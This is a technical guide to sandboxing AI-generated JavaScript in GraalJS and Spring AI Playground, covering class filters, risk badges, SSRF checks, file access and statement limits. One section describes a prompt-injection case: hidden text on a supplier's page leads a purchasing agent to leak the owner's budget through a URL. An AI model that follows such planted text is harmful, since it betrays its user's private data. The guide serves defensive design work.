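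Overridden methods need separate approval under a policy like this one. According to GraalVM, this is because a developer may approve a method knowing all its implementations, and a colleague may later override it in a subclass without realising that scripts can call it. The ALL policy sets `allowAccessInheritance(true)`, which removes this protection.

Even three approved members need careful review, because `add` can use a lot of host memory if the two numbers differ enormously in magnitude. A small host class with one exported method that checks its arguments before adding them would be easier to secure than `BigDecimal`.

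### Can a tool switch the blocks off?

Spring AI Playground's safety documentation lists seven threats that its built-in sandbox blocks, including a script that uses `Runtime` to start a program. It states that "no per-tool configuration can disable them". The Tool Studio guide also states that a tool's settings cannot turn off the deny list, but those settings include a field called `removeDenyClasses`.

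Spring AI Playground's *Safe Tool Specification* defines how the application combines a tool's settings with the defaults:

```text
allow = (default allow + addAllowClasses) - removeAllowClasses
deny  = (default deny  + addDenyClasses)  - removeDenyClasses
if any entry is on both lists: reject the settings
```

The last step must compare entries as text. `java.lang.*` and `java.lang.Runtime` overlap as patterns, so a stricter comparison would reject the application's own defaults. Applying these rules to four versions of a tool gives the following results:

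| Change to the tool's settings | Outcome | Badge |
|---|---|---|
| None | The filter refuses `Runtime` and `Method` | L0 |
| Add `java.lang.Runtime` to the allow list | The application rejects the settings, because the entry is on both lists | None |
| Remove `java.lang.Runtime` from the deny list | The filter accepts `Runtime` through `java.lang.*` | L5 |
| Remove `java.lang.reflect.*` from the deny list | The filter accepts `Method` through `java.lang.*` | L3 |

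The claim is therefore wrong for `removeDenyClasses`, at least if the application follows its specification. The default allow list already includes `java.lang.*`, so removing one deny entry allows `Runtime`. The claim is correct for `addAllowClasses`, and a running script cannot edit its own settings.

The settings are part of the tool's JSON file, so a tool from a stranger comes with any relaxed restrictions its author chose. The file also contains a summary of the tool's permissions, which the application writes at publication and does not recalculate each time it loads the tool. Under the specification, other programs should recompute a foreign tool's permissions instead of trusting the summary.

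### What the risk badges measure

The badge column refers to a risk level that Spring AI Playground shows beside each tool. The application calculates it from the tool's settings, and the most serious change determines the level.

| Badge | Changes to the class lists | Other changes | Project's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None | Publish automatically after a Local Pass |
| L3 | One or two ordinary deny entries removed, or an ordinary class allowed | Network access to named hosts, or reading files | Publish by default, after reviewing hosts and paths |
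| L4 | Three or more deny entries removed, or classes allowed for reflection, networking or reading files | Network access to any host, or writing files | Review before publishing |
| L5 | `System`, `Runtime`, `Process` or `ProcessBuilder` made available, or file-writing classes allowed | None | Trusted authors only |

Levels L1 and L2 exist, but no current rule assigns them to these tools. Spring AI Playground's *MCP Server Safety* also describes risk levels for external servers. The application cannot inspect those servers' code, so L3 means something different for them than for a JavaScript tool.

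The rules rate reflection too low. Removing `java.lang.Class` or `java.lang.reflect.*` from the deny list counts as one ordinary removal, which gives an L3 and a recommendation to publish by default. If the host access policy exposes public members, that single removal can defeat the whole filter, so it should be L5, like `Runtime`. Elsewhere the guide describes L5 as including "reflection escape", but its scoring table doesn't match.

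Unfamiliar classes present a similar problem, because the badge depends on lists of known dangerous classes and any other addition counts as L3. A third-party class that starts programs would therefore get the same badge as one that formats phone numbers.

The specification's pseudocode for the badge also has an error. It looks for `Runtime` and the other critical classes among the deny entries that remain, instead of those the tool has removed. As written, it would give an unmodified tool an L5 and a tool that removed all four critical entries an L4. The guide's scoring table gives the sensible version.

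As the maintainers say, the policy enforces restrictions, not the badge. The executor works out the permitted classes afresh for every call, and an L5 tool runs with all the access its settings grant. The badge affects people's decisions. An author sees it before publishing, and in the project's design for human approval, a new tool above L0 asks for confirmation on every call by default, though the author can turn that off after reading a warning.

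The badge also appears in the audit log, which by specification records the risk level and a summary of the permissions for each call. The summary covers network and file access and has a yes-or-no field for Java classes, but does not list the classes. An auditor who finds an L5 call must open the tool's settings to see which class the author made available. An organisation that wants enforcement can make its build or import process reject any tool with a non-empty `removeDenyClasses` or `addAllowClasses`. None of the application's 86 bundled tools changes the class lists, so the rule would not affect them.

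### Deny lists against allow lists

A deny list has to name every dangerous class that a script could look up. GraalVM finds classes through the host's class loader, so scripts could look up public classes from the application's libraries as well as Java's own. A large application can have hundreds of libraries, and any upgrade may add a dangerous class that isn't on the list. An allow list has to name only the classes that scripts need, and omitting one breaks a script without exposing the host.

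Mozilla's Rhino, an older JavaScript engine for Java, let the host decide which classes a script could reach through an interface called `ClassShutter`. Nashorn, another older engine, at first offered only full Java access or none. A 2015 update to Java 8 added a similar interface, `ClassFilter`, which OpenJDK had proposed.

Oracle's *The Nashorn Java API* demonstrates the interface with a filter that blocks only `java.io.File`. The sample script prints the location of the Java installation using `java.lang.System`, then fails when it looks up `File`. A developer who copied this filter would leave `Runtime` available to scripts. Oracle also warns there that a class filter is not enough to run untrusted scripts securely.

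An embedder who moves from Nashorn to GraalJS should not assume that two earlier protections still apply. Nashorn blocked reflection automatically whenever the host supplied a class filter, but in GraalJS the host access policy has to block it. OpenJDK also expected hosts to run untrusted scripts under Java's security manager, which checked sensitive operations such as opening files, regardless of which class requested them. Java has since deprecated the security manager, and JDK 24 permanently disabled it.

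GraalVM's own examples also need care. Its *Java Interoperability* guide opens with a filter that accepts every class, combined with the ALL policy. Its migration guide points Nashorn users to `hostClassFilter`, which GraalVM deprecated in version 19.0. The current method is `allowHostClassLookup`.

Partial restrictions proved weak in Elasticsearch, a widely used search server. In 2014, Elastic, its developer, made Groovy, a general-purpose JVM language, the default for scripts. Lists of permitted classes and forbidden methods, built on Groovy's `SecureASTCustomizer` class, restricted what scripts could do. In early 2015, a flaw, CVE-2015-1427, let remote attackers bypass these restrictions and run shell commands on the server. Elastic responded by disabling Groovy scripts in requests by default. In 2016 it introduced Painless, a language written for Elasticsearch that limits scripts to an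 allow list of classes, methods and fields. Elastic removed Groovy in version 6.0, released in 2017.

Apache Groovy's documentation now describes *SecureASTCustomizer* as "not a sandbox and not a security boundary", because it restricts a script's grammar and cannot control what permitted code does at run time. Most embedders cannot change languages as Elasticsearch did, but they can copy its approach of listing permitted members as well as permitted classes.

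According to Ping Identity's *Scripting environment*, scripts in AM's legacy engine reach outside functions mainly through Java classes on an allow list. Scripts in the newer engine instead use objects that the host supplies, called bindings.

A deny list is still useful for catching a careless allow entry, such as `java.lang.*` when it also matches `java.lang.reflect.Method`. However, an exact deny entry does not match classes nested inside the named class, because Java writes their full names with a dollar sign, as in `java.util.Map$Entry`. A package that mixes safe and unsafe classes requires exact names. Apache's JEXL, a small expression language for Java programs, supports this directly. Apache Commons' *Class JexlPermissions.ClassPermissions* gives denying a package while allowing a few of its classes as a typical use.

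### A procedure for class lookup

Most model-written scripts do not need Java classes at all. JavaScript has its own text, date and collection types, and Spring AI Playground also enables Temporal, a newer JavaScript interface for dates and times. The project notes that its helper functions make `Java.type` rarely necessary. An embedder can therefore work through these steps and stop at the first one that meets the need:

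1. Leave `allowHostClassLookup` unset, so that `Java.type` does not exist.
2. If a script needs something that JavaScript lacks, write a host function or a small exported class for that purpose, and pass it to the script directly.
3. If the script must look up a Java class, put its exact full name on the allow list. Do not use a package pattern.
4. Approve the constructors and methods one at a time with `allowAccess`. Check what each method returns, and leave out any that can return a `Class`, a class loader or another object nobody has reviewed.
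5. Keep a short deny list as a check on later edits, with no setting that lets a tool remove entries from it.

The tests should cover names the filter must refuse, the class it must accept, and what the script can do with an object of that class. The following code tests the `BigDecimal` context from earlier, with `newGuestContext()` again standing for the application's own method:

```java
String[] blocked = {
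    "java.lang.Runtime",
    "java.lang.ProcessBuilder",
    "java.lang.Class",
    "java.lang.ClassLoader",
    "java.lang.reflect.Method",
    "java.lang.invoke.MethodHandles",
    "java.util.ServiceLoader",
    "java.math.BigInteger"
};

try (Context context = newGuestContext()) {
    Value canLookUp = context.eval("js", """
        name => {
            try { Java.type(name); return true; }
            catch (refused) { return false; }
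        }""");

    for (String name : blocked) {
        Class.forName(name);   // throws if the test misspells a name
        if (canLookUp.execute(name).asBoolean())
            throw new AssertionError("Not blocked: " + name);
    }

    String result = context.eval("js", """
        const Decimal = Java.type('java.math.BigDecimal');
        const sum = new Decimal('0.1').add(new Decimal('0.2'));
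        sum.toPlainString() + ' ' + typeof sum.getClass""").asString();

    if (!result.equals("0.3 undefined"))
        throw new AssertionError(result);
}
```

The list of classes the test expects to be refused includes `BigInteger` because it is harmless and shares a package with `BigDecimal`. If someone replaces the exact name `java.math.BigDecimal` in the filter with `java.math.*`, the test fails. The host calls `Class.forName` to confirm that each class exists, since GraalJS gives the same error for a misspelt name as for a refused one. The final script checks that the approved methods work and that `getClass` is missing. If `getClass` is present, the context may permit reflection even if the class filter is correct.

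Scripts can also look up classes through global variables, as in `java.lang.Runtime`. According to GraalVM, `Java.type` throws an error immediately if it cannot provide a class, but the global variables may silently treat an unresolved name as a package. The expression `java.lang.Runtime` can therefore succeed even when the filter has refused the class, so a test of the filter has to call one of the class's methods. Embedders who do not need these variables can remove them by setting `js.java-package-globals` to false.

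## Giving the script functions it may call

A script with no access to the host can transform the data it receives, but it cannot look up a price, open a document or send a message unless the host supplies functions that do these things. These functions run with all the privileges of the host process, whatever the context's settings. According to GraalVM, every method a host exposes to guest code becomes part of the host's attack surface, the code an attacker can try to misuse.

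### Exporting one method

A developer can expose a Java method by marking it with `@HostAccess.Export` and giving the script an object of its class:

```java
public class Stock {
    @HostAccess.Export
    public int count(String item) {
        return "lamp".equals(item) ? 12 : 0;
    }

    public void shutDown() { System.exit(0); }
}
```

```java
context.getBindings("js").putMember("stock", new Stock());
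context.eval("js", "stock.count('lamp')");   // returns 12
context.eval("js", "stock.shutDown()");      // throws an error
```

`putMember` creates a global variable, `stock`, in the script's context. The script can call `count`, but the call to `shutDown` fails with an "Unknown identifier" error because that method has no annotation. Both the class and the method must be public.

The annotation applies across the whole application. Any context with the EXPLICIT policy that receives a `Stock` object can call `count`, even if it runs scripts for a less trusted user. An embedder with two groups of scripts can define an annotation for each group and pass the right one to `allowAccessAnnotatedBy`.

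Subclasses do not inherit the annotation. If a subclass of `Stock` overrides `count`, scripts cannot call the new version until its author marks it too, for the same reason that overridden methods need separate approval under `allowAccess`. This can break framework-generated code. According to a bug report on GitHub, the Java framework Micronaut generated a class that implemented an exported method but left out the annotation, so GraalVM did not expose the method. Calling `allowAccessInheritance(true)` would expose it, along with every other override of an exported method. A small handwritten class that calls the generated one is a narrower fix.

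### What a function returns

The type of a function's return value determines how much host code the script can reach through it.

| Return value | What the script receives | Host code the script can run by using it |
|---|---|---|
| Number, boolean or string | A plain value | None |
| Proxy | Something that behaves like a JavaScript object, array or function | The methods that implement the proxy |
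| Any other Java object | A reference to that object | Every member that the host access policy permits |

Plain values are the safest for a function to return. A function can also return a larger structure as JSON text, which the script converts into its own objects with `JSON.parse`.

A proxy, as GraalVM's *Interface Proxy* defines it, is a Java object that imitates a guest-language object by implementing a special interface. The script gets the operations in that interface and none of the object's other methods. For example, an exported method can end with this line:

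```java
return ProxyObject.fromMap(Map.of("item", "lamp", "count", 12));
```

The script can then read `result.count` as it would on any JavaScript object. `Map.of` creates an immutable map, so the script cannot change it. With an ordinary `HashMap`, an assignment in the script would change the host's data. The map should contain only plain values and other proxies, because the proxy passes any raw Java object inside it to the script unwrapped.

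Reading from a proxy may run host code that isn't visible in the script. GraalVM's documentation gives the example of a proxy array that reports the largest possible length and calculates each element when the script reads it. The host developer has to review that code as carefully as any exported method.

Returning a raw Java object is reasonable only under a narrow host access policy. Under EXPLICIT, the script can do almost nothing with an object from an ordinary library. If the embedder later allows public access, the script can call all the public methods of any such object that a function returns, even though the function's code hasn't changed.

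### Keeping a guest object after the call

Objects also travel from the script to the host. Under the default EXPLICIT policy, a host that stores a guest object also keeps its memory in use until the context closes. Under SCOPED, where such objects expire when the host method returns, a method that needs something for longer has to arrange it:

```java
@HostAccess.Export
public void onFinish(Value title, Value callback) {
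    this.title = title.asString();   // copies the text into a Java string
    callback.pin();                  // keeps this guest object valid
    this.callback = callback;
}
```

Copying is preferable where it works, because the host then holds ordinary Java data. `pin()` exempts one object from scoping, and the annotation `@HostAccess.DisableMethodScoping` exempts all of a method's parameters. GraalVM's embedding guide misspells the annotation as `DisableMethodScope`. Its examples of scoped methods also omit `public`, without which the export has no effect.

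Scoping matters most when guest code runs in an isolate, which has its own garbage collector. If a host object and a guest object refer to each other, neither collector can detect that the pair is no longer in use. GraalVM therefore requires scoping under its ISOLATED policy.

### GraalVM's six duties for exposed code

GraalVM lists six concerns for host code that interacts with guest code: input validation, reentrancy, thread safety, resource consumption, privileged functionality and side channels. The following class mishandles all six. If the script supplies the right access code, the class returns several copies of a note, each formatted by a function from the script.

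```java
public class Notes {
    private final Path folder;
    private final String accessCode;
    private final StringBuilder out = new StringBuilder();

    public Notes(Path folder, String accessCode) {
        this.folder = folder;
        this.accessCode = accessCode;
    }

    @HostAccess.Export
    public String read(String code, String name, int copies, Value format)
            throws IOException {
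        if (!accessCode.equals(code)) return "";
        String text = Files.readString(folder.resolve(name));
        out.setLength(0);
        for (int i = 0; i < copies; i++)
            out.append(format.execute(text).asString());
        return out.toString();
    }
}
```

| Duty | Fault in `read` |
|---|---|
| Input validation | `name` can be an absolute path or contain `..`, so it can lead outside the folder |
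| Reentrancy | `format` can call `read` again, which clears `out` while the outer call is still using it |
| Thread safety | Two contexts that share the object can write to `out` at the same time |
| Resource consumption | Nothing limits the file's size, the number of copies or the length of the formatted text |
| Privileged functionality | The method reads files for a script whose context denies file access |
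| Side channels | `equals` can return sooner for some wrong codes than for others, which a script could measure |

Adding `synchronized` would solve only the threading problem. Java lets a thread re-enter a lock it already holds, so a nested call from `format` would still clear the text.

It is easier to remove the causes than to guard against each one:

```java
public class Notes {
    private static final int MAX_LENGTH = 20_000;
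    private final Map<String, String> notes;

    public Notes(Map<String, String> notes) {
        this.notes = Map.copyOf(notes);
    }

    @HostAccess.Export
    public String read(String name) {
        String text = name == null ? null : notes.get(name);
        if (text == null)
            throw new IllegalArgumentException("No such note");
        return text.substring(0, Math.min(text.length(), MAX_LENGTH));
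    }
}
```

Before the script starts, the host now loads the notes that the current user may see. `name` is only a key in an immutable map, so it cannot point to another file. The method has no shared text to overwrite and calls no guest code. The script can format and copy the note itself. The method doesn't compare anything with a secret, so its timing reveals nothing about one. A script can still call `read` in a loop, so the context's limits need to cover that. GraalVM's limit on processor time includes time spent in host methods.

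Under the EXPLICIT host access policy, a host method that declares a `Map` parameter can receive a guest object that behaves like a map. According to GraalVM, guest code can put any implementation behind such an object. The object might return an acceptable value when the host checks an entry and a different one when the host uses it. String and number parameters avoid this problem, and the CONSTRAINED policy turns off the conversion of guest objects to types like `Map`.

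Host and guest code can also interact outside exported methods. When a script prints a line, it triggers a call to the output stream that the host supplied, and file operations trigger calls to a custom file system in the same way. GraalVM's documentation also warns against implementing a third-party Java interface by forwarding all its calls to guest code, because the library behind that interface was written on the assumption that the results can be trusted.

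### Fetching web pages

Spring AI Playground gives its tools helper functions for the web, files, parsing and logging. The web function, `fetch`, works much like the browser function of the same name. It follows at most five redirects, accepts responses of up to 10 MB and times out each request after 30 seconds.

A server that fetches addresses on someone else's behalf risks server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets it to contact a place that the attacker cannot reach. As Nette's *SSRF Protection* explains, these places include the server's own machine, its private network and the cloud metadata address 169.254.169.254, which can reveal access keys. To prevent this, Spring AI Playground runs these steps in its default mode, `strict`:

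1. Refuse any address that does not use `http` or `https`.
2. If the host part is a numeric IP address, take that address. Otherwise, look up the name and take every address that the lookup returns. Refuse the request if the lookup fails or returns nothing.
3. Refuse the request if any of these addresses is private or reserved. This covers the local machine, private networks, link-local addresses such as the metadata one, multicast, and the 100.64.0.0/10 range that internet providers share among customers, which Java's own test for private addresses misses.

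The lookup matters because a harmless-looking public name can point to a private address. LangChain's *utils/ssrf* documents a check that examines names and numeric addresses but does no lookup, so it cannot catch this.

A public page can redirect a request to a private address, so the host should repeat its address check at every redirect, as Warlock.js' *Outbound policy (SSRF guard)* does. Spring AI Playground documents a limit of five redirects but not whether it repeats the check. A domain name can also resolve to a different address between the check and the connection, so the host should connect to the exact address it checked.

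The check does not cover requests that other parts of the application make. In March 2026, Spring's *CVE-2026-22742* (2026) disclosed a high-severity SSRF flaw in Spring AI, the framework that Spring AI Playground uses. One of the framework's model connectors fetched images and other media from user-supplied addresses without enough validation. Versions 1.0.5 and 1.1.4 fix it.

### A baseline that still reaches the internet

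A tool with default settings can contact any public host, although Spring AI Playground describes its baseline as "no network, no filesystem". One tool in *Default Tools* fetches a repository's details from GitHub and has the lowest risk badge, L0. The description is accurate for the script's context, which has no network privilege of its own, but `fetch` is a host function, and the host has full network access.

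| Network mode | Hosts a tool can contact | Private-address check | Badge from this setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| `blocked` | None, because `fetch` does not exist | Not needed | L0 |
| `strict` (default) | Any public host | Runs | L0 |
| `allowlist` | Hosts that the author names, including private ones | Does not run | L3, or L4 for a list that admits every host |
| `open` | Any host, public or private | Does not run | L4 |

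Setting a tool's mode to `allowlist` or `open` turns off the SSRF check, although the project claims that a tool's settings cannot do this. Turning it off is useful in `allowlist` mode because some tools need to call a server inside the company. A tool that needs the whole public web should stay on `strict`, which allows this and still protects the private network.

None of these measures stops a script that holds private data from sending it to any public server, even by adding it to the URL of an ordinary page request. The private-address check only protects internal servers from the script. The badges rank this risk in the wrong order, giving an L3 to a tool that can contact only `api.github.com` and an L0 to a tool that can send data to every public host.

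The badge also doesn't reflect combinations of settings. Permission to read files gives a tool an L3 whether its network mode is `blocked` or `strict`, even though only a tool in `strict` mode can publish what it reads instead of just returning it. An embedder who copies this design should make `blocked` the default, have each tool declare the hosts it needs, and keep the private-address check for hosts meant to be public.

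### Reading and writing files

The file functions, which the project groups under the name `safety.fs`, do nothing until a tool's author turns on reading or writing. They then work inside a root folder. For every path, the host joins the script's text to the root, removes any `..` steps and checks that the result still lies under the root. With `/home/ana` as the root, the check works like this:

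| Path from the script | After joining and cleaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `work/plan.txt` | `/home/ana/work/plan.txt` | Accepted |
| `work/../plan.txt` | `/home/ana/plan.txt` | Accepted |
| `../../etc/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` | Refused |
| `/etc/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` | Refused |

The check handles these cases correctly, but the default root is the user's whole home directory, which holds personal documents and, for many programs, login keys and browser data. Spring AI Playground also stores a file there that determines which bundled tools agents can call, and a tool with write permission could change it. Setting the environment variable `TOOL_STUDIO_FS_BASE` to a dedicated folder fixes this for the whole application. A tool can also set its own root, so its author can narrow the access or carelessly widen it.

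Symbolic links, which are file-system entries that point to another location, can defeat the check because it cleans up only the text of the path. If the root contains a link to a folder elsewhere, a path through that link looks as though it stays inside. The project warns that its `find` function follows links. The file functions include none for creating links, so a script would need to find one already there, perhaps in a downloaded archive or a cloned repository. A host can resolve links before it compares the paths:

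```java
Path root = base.toRealPath();
Path file = root.resolve(name).toRealPath();
if (!file.startsWith(root))
    throw new SecurityException("Outside the permitted folder");
```

This works for existing files. Before creating a new file, the host has to resolve the parent folder instead. If other programs can change the folder while the script runs, one of them could still swap in a link after the check.

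### Parsers that create or return Java objects

Parsing text can be unsafe because a parser in the host runs outside the class filter. Spring AI Playground uses the SnakeYAML library to read YAML, a common format for configuration files. YAML text can contain tags that start with `!!` and name a Java class, and the project warns that the loader creates objects of those classes. The deny list doesn't prevent this, because the script never looks up a class. Converting the result to plain data before the script receives it doesn't prevent it either, because the object already exists by then.

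SnakeYAML's own type check used to have the same weakness. According to GitLab's *CVE-2022-1471* (2022), the library threw an error for an object of the wrong type only after creating it, which allowed remote code execution. In *Do not allow global tags by default*, SnakeYAML's maintainer announced that version 2.0 would disable global tags unless a developer enabled them. Foojay's *SnakeYaml 2.0* shows that version rejecting a global tag with an error.

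The project's warning may therefore be out of date, depending on which SnakeYAML version the application includes. Until someone checks, tools should parse only YAML from trusted sources, as the project advises. An embedder writing a similar helper should explicitly request SnakeYAML's `SafeConstructor` so that the helper's safety does not depend on a library default.

The HTML helper returns a raw `Document` object from jsoup, a Java library for HTML, and scripts can call that object's methods. jsoup's classes do not carry GraalVM's export annotation, so this is further evidence that the application's host access policy exposes public members in bulk. The deny list does not help here, just as it does not help against `getClass`, because the script already has the object. Spring AI Playground says the worst that can happen is that a tool calls jsoup methods, because the deny list blocks every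 means of escape. To confirm that, someone would have to review every public method of `Document`, and of every object those methods return, after each jsoup update.

The XML helper is a better example to follow. It rejects document type declarations and external entities, which can make a parser open files or web addresses, and returns a proxy tree of tags, attributes, text and children. The HTML helper could return the same kind of tree.

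### Secrets in logs

A tool often needs an access key. Spring AI Playground can read one from an environment variable and pass it to the script as a global variable. If the script prints the key with `console.log`, the application hides it by searching each log message for the key's complete value.

This catches a leftover debugging line, which is the most likely mistake, but misses a key that the script prints in two halves or encodes in Base64 first. The application also treats a setting as secret only if the whole setting is a reference to an environment variable, so it does not add a key to its list of secrets if the author puts the variable inside a longer text, such as a web address.

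Masking also has no bearing on what a script sends through `fetch`. The authenticated host function that Cloudflare describes would avoid the whole problem.

### Permitted calls that leak data together

Helper functions can leak private data when used together, even if none of them has a flaw. Suppose a small-business owner asks an agent to compare a supplier's published desk prices with the spending limit in `budget.txt`. The agent can use two of Spring AI Playground's bundled tools, `extractPageContent` and `readTextFile`.

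| Call | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the supplier's price page | The address is public | Permitted. The page also contains hidden text telling agents to request a quote by opening another page, with the buyer's limit in its address |
| Read `budget.txt` | The path is inside the root | Permitted |
| Fetch the quote page, with the limit in its address | The address is public | Permitted. The supplier's server records the limit |

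The supplier now knows how much the firm will pay. The scripts looked up no Java classes, stayed within every limit and printed no secrets. A list of allowed hosts would not have prevented the leak, because the task requires the supplier's site to be on it. The leak depends on the model following the hidden text. A well-trained model may refuse, but developers cannot rely on it to refuse every time.

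Every check in the table tests whether a tool may perform an action, not whether the owner wanted the budget to go to the supplier. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) draws the same distinction for credentials, which may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to take.

### Applying the rule of two

The rule of two that Lovell cites comes from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). It says that within one session, an agent may do only two of the following three things, which are handling untrustworthy input, using private data and taking outside action. A session is everything an agent does before it starts again with an empty context window (the text a model works from). An agent that needs all three should work under supervision.

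The purchasing agent has all three. It cannot give up untrustworthy input, because it has to read the supplier's page. It could give up private data by only collecting the prices and leaving the comparison to the owner. It could also give up external communication partway through the session, using a one-way switch that Meta describes. The agent would fetch the prices first, and the host would then turn off `fetch` for the rest of the session before allowing access to the budget. The hidden text would still be in the model's context, but the agent could no longer act on it. The switch has to close every route out, including a chat window that automatically loads images from addresses in the model's answer.

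Spring AI Playground's tool settings do not support such a switch, because a tool's permissions do not depend on what the agent has already read. A user could approximate it by holding two conversations, changing which tools the server exposes between them, and carrying only the prices over to the second.

The firm can follow the rule and still be harmed. The supplier's hidden text could lead the agent to recommend a poor offer, and Meta lists this kind of misinformation among the outcomes the rule does not prevent. The rule also does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, so an agent that reads only trusted input can satisfy it and still delete the wrong file.

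### Asking a person to approve each call

For agents that need all three properties, Meta's alternative is supervision, usually by a person who approves actions. Spring AI Playground's specification defines three approval modes. In `REQUIRED` mode, the server asks the calling program for confirmation before the tool runs, and refuses the call if the person declines, the request times out or the program cannot ask. `AUTO_APPROVE` leaves the decision to the calling program, and `DISABLED` turns confirmation off.

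By default, a new tool needs approval only if it is above L0, which causes trouble in the purchasing example. A new file-reading tool would need the owner's approval to read `budget.txt`, even though the owner wants it read. A new tool that fetches public pages would send the spending limit to the supplier without approval unless the author set it to `REQUIRED` by hand.

Even then, the owner would see a request to open a quote page on the site of a supplier they had just asked about. They would have to read the full address and recognise their own limit in it, which they couldn't do if the agent had encoded the number. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without thinking. Approval works better for actions whose effects are clear from the request, such as paying a stated sum to a named account, than for page requests that an agent makes dozens of times a day.

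Approving a tool call also does not mean approving each thing the tool does. One script can read a file and send it somewhere, while the person sees only the tool's name and arguments. To get approval for each action in code that a model has just written, the host would have to ask inside the helper functions while the script waits. Lovell describes how LangChain's interpreter saves the script's entire memory and restores it when the answer arrives, even days later. A GraalJS helper function that waited for the answer would keep the script running, and Spring AI Playground would cancel the script after 30 seconds. Spring AI Playground avoids this by asking before the script starts, when nobody can yet see which files it will read or what it will send.

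## Limiting the number of statements

A statement limit stops endless loops. The host sets the maximum number of JavaScript statements each context can execute, and the engine cancels the context when the script tries to exceed it.

### How the engine counts

GraalJS parses a script into a syntax tree, whose nodes represent pieces of the program such as additions, calls and loops. It executes the nodes directly at first, then compiles the parts that run most often to machine code. Truffle, the framework beneath GraalJS, lets language developers tag these nodes. GraalVM's *Class StandardTags.StatementTag* defines the statement tag as marking the places where a debugger should halt when a programmer steps through the code. Parts of a statement usually don't have their own statement tag, so the line `total = a * b + c` counts once, and would still count once with twenty more terms.

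*Fast, Flexible, Polyglot Instrumentation Support for Debuggers and other Tools* (Van De Vanter, Seaton and colleagues, 2018) describes how a tool can watch tagged nodes while a program runs, and names caps on statement counts as one use. The tool chooses its nodes with a query, which can be as broad as "every statement". Truffle puts a wrapper node around each chosen node, and the wrapper reports to a probe node just before and after the original executes. The probe passes the report to any tool that has asked for it.

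Two listings of GraalVM 21.0's compiled code show the cap itself. code.yawk.at's *final class com.oracle.truffle.polyglot.PolyglotLimits$EngineLimits* contains the part that selects nodes, and code.yawk.at's *final class com.oracle.truffle.polyglot.PolyglotLimits$StatementIncrementNode* the part that counts:

1. When the host creates the first context with a limit, GraalVM attaches a counting node to every tagged statement in that context's engine.
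2. The context's counter starts at the limit.
3. Each time execution enters a tagged statement, the counting node subtracts one.
4. If the result is below zero, GraalVM cancels and closes the context, calls the host's listener if there is one, and throws an exception.

A script cannot get around the statement limit by splitting its work across threads or inner contexts. All threads in a context share one count, and GraalVM counts the statements of any inner context toward the outermost context's limit.

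### What counting costs

The subtraction happens at every statement, so it slows the script down. It also slows scripts that have no limit if they share the engine, according to GraalVM's *Class ResourceLimits.Builder*, which recommends benchmarking before production use. An application that also runs trusted, performance-critical scripts should run them in a separate engine.

Van De Vanter and colleagues measured two cases related to statement counting, using a Ruby program that draws the Mandelbrot set. One round took 0.044 seconds without instrumentation. With a Ruby callback that added one to a global variable at each new source line, it took 2.096 seconds, about 48 times as long. A breakpoint whose condition was never true added no measurable time. Neither case is a good stand-in for the statement counter. The callback has the overhead of calling a Ruby block, and calling even an empty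 block halved the program's speed. The breakpoint doesn't have to store a new number each time. The counter's slowdown is probably between the two, but that range is too wide to plan with. An embedder can measure the slowdown by timing the same scripts with no limit and with a limit they will never reach.

The first context with a statement limit can temporarily slow an engine that is already busy. The limit inserts new nodes, which makes GraalVM discard the compiled code that depends on the old ones and recompile it.

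### Two ways to set the limit

The embedder can set the limit through the `ResourceLimits` class or through a context option:

```java
static final Predicate<Source> PUBLIC_SOURCES =
        source -> !source.isInternal();

ResourceLimits limits = ResourceLimits.newBuilder()
        .statementLimit(500_000, PUBLIC_SOURCES)
        .build();

Context first = Context.newBuilder("js")
        .resourceLimits(limits)
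        .build();

Context second = Context.newBuilder("js")
        .option("sandbox.MaxStatements", "500000")
        .build();
```

| | `statementLimit` | `sandbox.MaxStatements` |
|---|---|---|
| Editions | No edition requirement in its documentation | Oracle GraalVM, and Community Edition from 25.1 with the isolate artifacts |
| Value that turns it off | 0 | Any negative number |
| Internal sources | Counted if the filter is null | Not counted unless `sandbox.MaxStatementsIncludeInternal` is true |
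| Contexts that share an engine | Must use the same filter object | Must use the same setting for internal sources |
| Notice to the host | Exception, and an optional `onLimit` listener | Exception |

GraalVM's *Enterprise Sandbox Resource Limits* records that the option was once available only in the paid edition. To use it, Community Edition now needs isolate artifacts, which are separate packages of the language built to run in an isolate. A Community host that runs GraalJS in its own heap should therefore use `statementLimit`, which has existed since version 19.3. Spring AI Playground uses `statementLimit` to set its limit of 500,000 statements.

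Internal sources are code that a programmer would not recognise as part of the script, such as the engine's own implementations of built-in functions. With a null filter, any tagged statements in them also count towards the limit, so the same script can have a higher statement count under `statementLimit(500_000, null)` than under the option. The filter in the code above removes that difference. It is a constant because GraalVM rejects a second context on the same engine if its filter is a different object, even one with identical code. The limits may differ between contexts.

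The values that turn the limit off are easy to set by accident. If a host reads the number from a settings file and a missing entry becomes 0, `statementLimit` accepts it and the script runs without a limit. The host should not start if the value is below one.

### A limit of two, step by step

GraalVM demonstrates the option with a limit of 2 and three evaluations in one context. If the option counts in the same way as the 21.0 listing, the counter moves like this:

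| Evaluation | Counter before | Counter after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `purpose = 41` | 2 | 1 | `purpose` is 41 |
| `purpose++` | 1 | 0 | `purpose` is 42 |
| `purpose++` | 0 | -1 | GraalVM cancels the context with "Maximum statements limit of 2 exceeded." |

A script can use its whole budget without failing, but the next statement fails. The counting node acts on entry, so that statement never runs and `purpose` does not reach 43. The example also shows that the budget covers the life of the context, not a single call to `eval`. If a host keeps one context open for a long conversation, a harmless one-line script can fail because earlier scripts used up the count.

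### How many loop iterations fit into 500,000

Counting a loop by eye is less reliable than it looks. GraalVM's *Profiling Command Line Tools* runs a program that finds the first 5,000 prime numbers and uses a tool called CPU Tracer to record how often each statement executes. Nearly all the work happens in one loop, shown here with its variables renamed:

```javascript
while (f != null) {
    if (n % f.prime === 0) {
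        return false;
    }
    f = f.next;
}
return true;
```

| Code | Recorded executions |
|---|---|
| `f != null` | 234,117,338 |
| The `if` statement | 117,053,670 |
| `f = f.next` | 117,005,061 |
| `return false` | 48,609 |
| `return true` | 4,999 |

The program entered the loop body 117,053,670 times and exited the loop on a false condition 4,999 times, so it tested the condition 117,058,669 times. The tracer recorded exactly double that number. A full iteration therefore counts as four statements: two for the condition, one for the `if` and one for the assignment. If Playground's limit of 500,000 statements uses the same counting method as the tracer, it allows about 125,000 iterations of this loop.

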